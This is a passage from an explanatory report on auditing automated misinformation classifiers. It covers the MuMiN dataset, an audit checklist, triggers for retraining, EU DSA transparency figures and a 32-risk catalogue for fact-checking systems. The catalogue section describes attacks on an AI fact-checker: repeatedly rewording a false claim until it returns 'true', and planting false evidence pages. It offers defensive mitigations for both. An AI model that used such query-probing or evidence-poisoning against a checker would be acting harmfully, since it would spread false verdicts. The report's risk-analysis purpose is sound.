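Builders already publish facts about their data. The Bristol study recommends that they also state how they framed the problem, which methods they chose, where they work and who funded them. In such a statement, the CLARITI team would give its reason for the half-true rule and say that it did not judge whether the fact-checkers' verdicts were right. It would also say that the builders were data scientists at the University of Bristol and that REPHRAIN, a government-funded British research centre on online harms, supported the work.

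Disclosure helps most when someone who disagrees with a choice can redo the work with a different one. The MuMiN dataset allows this only in part. Nielsen and McConville published their rule for sorting verdicts, their collection software and the model that applied the rule. But for each claim, the dataset includes only a date, some keywords, the fact-checking organisation and the final category. Someone who thinks half-true claims are legitimate cannot pick them out without collecting the verdicts again. Adding a column with the original wording of each verdict would help that reader more than a page about the team's values. Funding matters more when the funder has a stake in the answers, as when a platform pays the fact-checkers whose verdicts train its classifier.

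The study recommends testing by place, language and topic, and repeating the tests as circumstances change. It also suggests training copies of a model on different fact-checkers' labels and comparing them, which would reveal the posts whose category depends on the choice of fact-checker. The builder would record each score, the number of examples behind it, and the dates of the test and the next one. Nielsen and McConville did not report MuMiN's scores by language, and their test sets contain too few factual claims to allow it.

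A builder can prevent the launch of a weak classifier by setting a rule before testing, such as "no automatic action in Romanian until at least 80% of a sample of 250 flagged Romanian posts prove to be misinformation". An auditor can then check whether the platform kept to the rule. Publishing weak scores without such a rule does not prevent a launch.

The recommendation on uncertainty covers both chance and ignorance. Twitter supplied only a sample of posts for some searches, so two people searching for "coronavirus" could have built different datasets by chance. Ignorance includes gaps in the data and information the builder threw away when merging labels. A builder can give a range for each score, report how the score changes when half-true claims move to the other category, and count the labels that nobody has checked.

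These figures matter because platforms may use a good score to justify removing human moderators. Even where moderators remain, one with 200 posts to read may ignore a confidence score of 0.62, so the uncertainty has to change what happens to the post. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called conformal prediction. The builder uses recent posts with trusted labels to set a cut-off, and the classifier returns "can't tell" when its confidence falls below that cut-off. The method can keep the error rate among the remaining answers below a chosen limit, such as 5%, with high probability. Platforms would want this guarantee most during breaking news, but it fails then because it holds only while new posts resemble the ones used to set the cut-off.

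### An audit sheet

The sheet below follows the order of the work. A platform, a regulator or a sceptical colleague could use it. Most of the evidence for the rows on splits and the threshold comes from the test plan described earlier.

| Step | Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Would two people who read it sort borderline posts the same way? | The written definition, its date, and 50 borderline posts that several people labelled separately | The only definition is a list of merged labels |
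| Unit | Does the penalty fall on the thing the program judged? | Flagged items with the judged part marked | The program scores accounts, but the notice calls a post false |
| Inputs | Did the program have this information when it had to decide? | Each variable, when it became available, and the score without it | The model uses replies that arrived days later |
| Label sources and mapping | Whose verdicts are these, and which wording became which label? | The original verdicts with links and dates | Only the final label survives |
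| Splits | Which events, dates and sources appear only in the test set? | Lists of the items in each set, and scores for each kind of split | The builder reports only a random split |
| Threshold | How many wrong flags does the platform accept to avoid one miss? | Precision and recall on recent posts from the platform | Nobody can say who chose the number |
| Action | What happens to a flagged post, and can the platform undo it? | The policy, a log of actions and sample notices | One threshold serves for both review and removal |
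| Appeals | Who decides, how fast, and does the answer reach the training data? | Appeals, reversals and waiting times by language and topic | Posts that won an appeal keep the label "misinformation" |

The published papers allow most of the sheet to be filled in for CLARITI.

| Step | What the papers record | What an auditor would say |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | False or misleading content, whatever the intent | Clear in words, but in practice the fact-checkers' verdicts define it |
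| Unit | Claims and tweets, as two separate tasks | Tweets inherit the claim's label even if they deny the claim |
| Inputs | Text, images, users, replies, retweets, articles and hashtags | Well documented, but many reactions came after the moment to act |
| Label sources and mapping | 115 named organisations and a published rule for their verdicts | Good, except that the original wording is missing |
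| Splits | By event, with random splits for comparison | Better than usual, though the largest event is always in training |
| Threshold | None | Somebody else would have to choose it |
| Action | None; the stated aim is to help people identify misinformation | The same score could lead to a warning or a ban |
| Appeals | None, although each claim names its fact-checker | A complaint could reach the organisation but not change the model |

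The blanks at the bottom are acceptable in a research dataset, but they become a fault if a platform trains a model on MuMiN and assumes that its builders settled those questions. The low scores on new events are another reason for caution.

### When to relabel, retrain or withdraw

Datasets go out of date. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues mention changed verdicts, deleted posts, and new platform terms or local rules as reasons to review a model. New events and successful appeals are also good reasons. Builders should decide in advance how to respond to each.

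| Trigger | First step | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A fact-checker revises a verdict | Stop automatic action on posts that match the claim | Relabel the examples, restore penalised posts, and retrain if the model still flags the claim |
| Someone deletes a post | Remove it from the training and test sets | Retrain by a fixed date and publish new scores |
| A new event begins | Send posts about it to people | Retrain once there are enough verdicts |
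| The platform changes a rule | Compare the new rule with the definition | Relabel if the rule changes what counts; reset the threshold if it changes only the penalty |
| More appeals succeed | Read a random sample of recent flags | Raise the threshold, or withdraw the model for the affected language or topic |

When a fact-checker revises a verdict, the classifier's builder has to find every example labelled from the old one, which requires records that many builders don't keep. ClaimReview, the tagging standard for fact-checks, doesn't require an identifying number for each claim, and the MuMiN dataset names the fact-checking organisation but not the article. A builder who stores the web address of the fact-check beside each label can find the affected examples in minutes. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to correct a published verdict,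 although fact-checkers do this by hand dozens of times a year.

Retraining changes only future decisions. If a platform demoted 3,000 posts because of a verdict that a fact-checker later withdrew, those posts stay demoted until someone restores them. The platform also needs to remove the strikes against their authors.

As posts are deleted, the test set shrinks and its mix of posts changes, so scores from March and October may differ even if the model hasn't changed. The builder should rerun the old model on the reduced test set before claiming that a new one is better. Builders who can no longer refresh their data, like MuMiN's users after Twitter ended free academic access, should set an end date for the model's use.

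The number of successful appeals and the success rate can both mislead. Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 flags in each of two months. In the first month 400 authors appeal and 100 win, and in the second 800 appeal and 200 win. The success rate is 25% in both months, but twice as many flags are overturned in the second. The classifier may have got worse, or the platform may have made its appeal button easier to find. Reviewing 300 random flags from each month would help distinguish these explanations, because the sample would include flags that nobody appealed.

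### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, makes parts of the audit sheet compulsory. It applies to online services, so these duties apply to a platform that runs a classifier but not to a research team that publishes one.

In the EU, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's own rules must give its reasons and say whether it used automated means. It must also send this explanation to a public database without undue delay. According to the European Commission, platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. The largest platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year.

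Article 20, whose text appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, covers appeals. A platform must reverse a wrong decision without undue delay and give the person who complained a reasoned answer. A program may make the first decision, but qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be fully automated. People can then take the dispute to an independent body, but the platform doesn't have to follow its ruling.

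### What the platforms reported

Platforms used to publish their transparency reports in different formats. In early 2026 they published the first reports on a common template, which the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents as a way to compare the reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and found problems in all of them.

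The table gives the platforms' own overall figures. The last column is a calculation from the other three. If a share π of the items broke the rules, the misses make up (1 − r)π of all items and the wrong flags rπ(1 − P)/P, where r is recall and P is precision. Together they must equal 1 − A, where A is accuracy, so

π = (1 − A) / ((1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P).

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
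|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145%, which is impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

The platforms can't all have measured the same thing. YouTube's figures look like those of a system that scanned everything and flagged hardly any of it, and a program that flagged nothing would have been just as accurate. TikTok's figures look like those of a system tested almost entirely on posts that broke the rules. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content TikTok acted on, which is exactly the figure TikTok gives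 for recall. If TikTok calculated recall that way, violations that nobody found don't count as misses. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, but each might come from a different sample or average.

The reports also don't match the public database. YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its rules, but the database holds about 170,000. X reported 20.9 million, but the database has none. Pinterest gave no accuracy figures by language or country, and Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead of language. Trujillo and colleagues advise researchers to check the data against other sources before drawing broad comparisons. KPMG (2026) compared the independent audits and found that results are improving but that moderation and transparency reporting remain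 difficult.

These accuracy figures don't show how accurately platforms classify misinformation, because they cover all of a platform's rules together. TikTok's largest categories of removals were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes. If 1% of its automated removals were for misinformation and half of those were wrong, the overall precision would fall by only about half a point. According to CADE's *Platforms publish first disinformation reports under DSA-aligned code*, separate reports under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation outline what companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok have done about the problem, but a description of measures doesn't show how often a classifier is wrong.

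Appeals give slightly more direct evidence of errors. Platforms reversed their decisions in 30% of the 165 million appeals they received over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. Those appeals also cover all platform rules, not only misinformation. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies that hear disputes, reports misinformation separately in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it reviewed 310 disputes about alleged misinformation that platforms had left up and disagreed with the platform in 96 of them (31%), compared with 63% for left-up content of all kinds. It reviewed only 12 removals for misinformation and appears to have upheld them all.

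These figures cover too few cases, and too selective a set, to give an error rate. People chose which cases to bring, and the centre judges whether a platform followed its own policies, which may allow a false post to stay. The centre only began accepting disputes about demotions and warning screens in March 2026, the last month of the period. These are often the penalties that matter for misinformation, so most users with a grievance could not have appeared in the figures. In 72% of all its decisions, the centre found for the user by default because the platform hadn't sent the content.

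Adding a column to the EU template for precision in each category of violation would answer part of the question. Estimating recall would still require a random sample of posts that the software did not flag.

### A catalogue of 32 risks

The audit sheet starts from the builder's choices, but an auditor can also start from what might go wrong. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (Yajima, Oka and Okubo, 2026) lists 32 risks for programs that return a verdict on a claim. Seventeen can arise in normal use and 15 through deliberate attacks.

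They arrange the risks in a chain adapted from an international safety standard. A risk factor, such as a language model inventing a fact, leads to a hazardous situation, such as a wrong verdict. That leads to harm when someone acts on the verdict or posts it.

| Stage | Normal use | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | 4 | 3 | Errors in design or by the AI; false pages that an attacker plants as evidence |
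| Hazardous situation | 4 | 4 | Wrong verdict; misleading explanation; biased output |
| Harm | 9 | 8 | False rumours; defamation; physical or financial damage |

In one of their scenarios, an attacker rewords the false claim that someone triggered an earthquake artificially until the program answers "true", then posts the claim with that verdict. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one "true", and 300 give 95%. A program that is right 99 times in 100 is therefore easy to exploit if attackers can try as often as they like. A builder could limit repeated queries about the same claim, or give every verdict a public page showing its date, the exact wording and any contrary answers.

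Yajima and colleagues tried the catalogue on DEFAME, an open-source program that uses a language model to check claims with text and pictures. DEFAME plans which tools to use, runs searches, summarises the results, combines them with the claim, reaches a verdict and writes a justification. It can repeat the process up to three times. The researchers diagrammed how data move through the program and checked each point against the 32 risks. They found risk factors in DEFAME itself and in the outside tools, language models and search engines it uses. The hazardous situations all arose inside DEFAME, and the harms fell on its users, on social media and on third parties.

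They also applied STRIDE, a standard computer security checklist whose categories include tampering and information disclosure. With it they found ordinary security threats almost everywhere but did not identify harms such as defamation and the spread of rumours, which is unsurprising, since the catalogue lists those harms and STRIDE doesn't. They did the whole trial on paper, without running DEFAME to see whether any of the risks materialised. The catalogue doesn't rate how likely or serious each risk is, and its creators expect much the same result for other systems, so it can't yet help a builder choose the safer of two designs.

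The list is still useful for the later rows of the audit sheet, especially the question of who gets hurt, but less so for the early ones. No entry deals specifically with a poor definition of misinformation, or with a verdict that was sound when published but is now out of date. The listed harms also leave out the author of an accurate post who loses readers.

### Grounds for keeping a model away from decisions

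A platform has good reason not to deploy a classifier if nobody can state the definition of misinformation it uses, if its labels can't be traced to a source, or if nobody qualified is available to hear appeals. It also has good reason not to deploy one in a language for which the builder has too few examples to estimate precision. Deploying it there anyway means testing it on people who haven't agreed to the test and may have no way to complain.

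A model can pass these checks and still not be worth using. Suppose that 2% of posts are misinformation. Reviewers who read 1,000 random posts would then find about 20 such posts. If they find 150 among the 1,000 posts the model ranks highest, the model saves them a lot of work. If they find 30, users' reports may do better without the expense of a model. Builders should compare a model with random review and users' reports before they compare it with other models.

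Models between those cases can choose what people check but shouldn't make the final decision. A model falls in this group if many of its flags are wrong, if it relies on signals that don't show whether a claim is true, such as replies or writing style, or if it covers an event nobody has investigated yet. Satire, disputed science and claims whose wording mixes fact with opinion also need human review.

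The choice of which posts people check still affects the training data, which can continue to leave out posts that the model misses. If reviewers can read 1,000 posts a day, the platform could choose 100 of them at random. The builder could then estimate recall and would have some examples that the old model would have missed.

Refusing to automate also causes harm, because false posts stay up while people work through the queue. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues would add that a platform can also change its recommendation system. These systems promote whatever keeps people on the site, and misinformation consistently attracts attention. They warn that automated detection can let platforms carry on with business as usual. A classifier could pass every row of the audit sheet while the same company's recommendation system spreads the posts the classifier missed.
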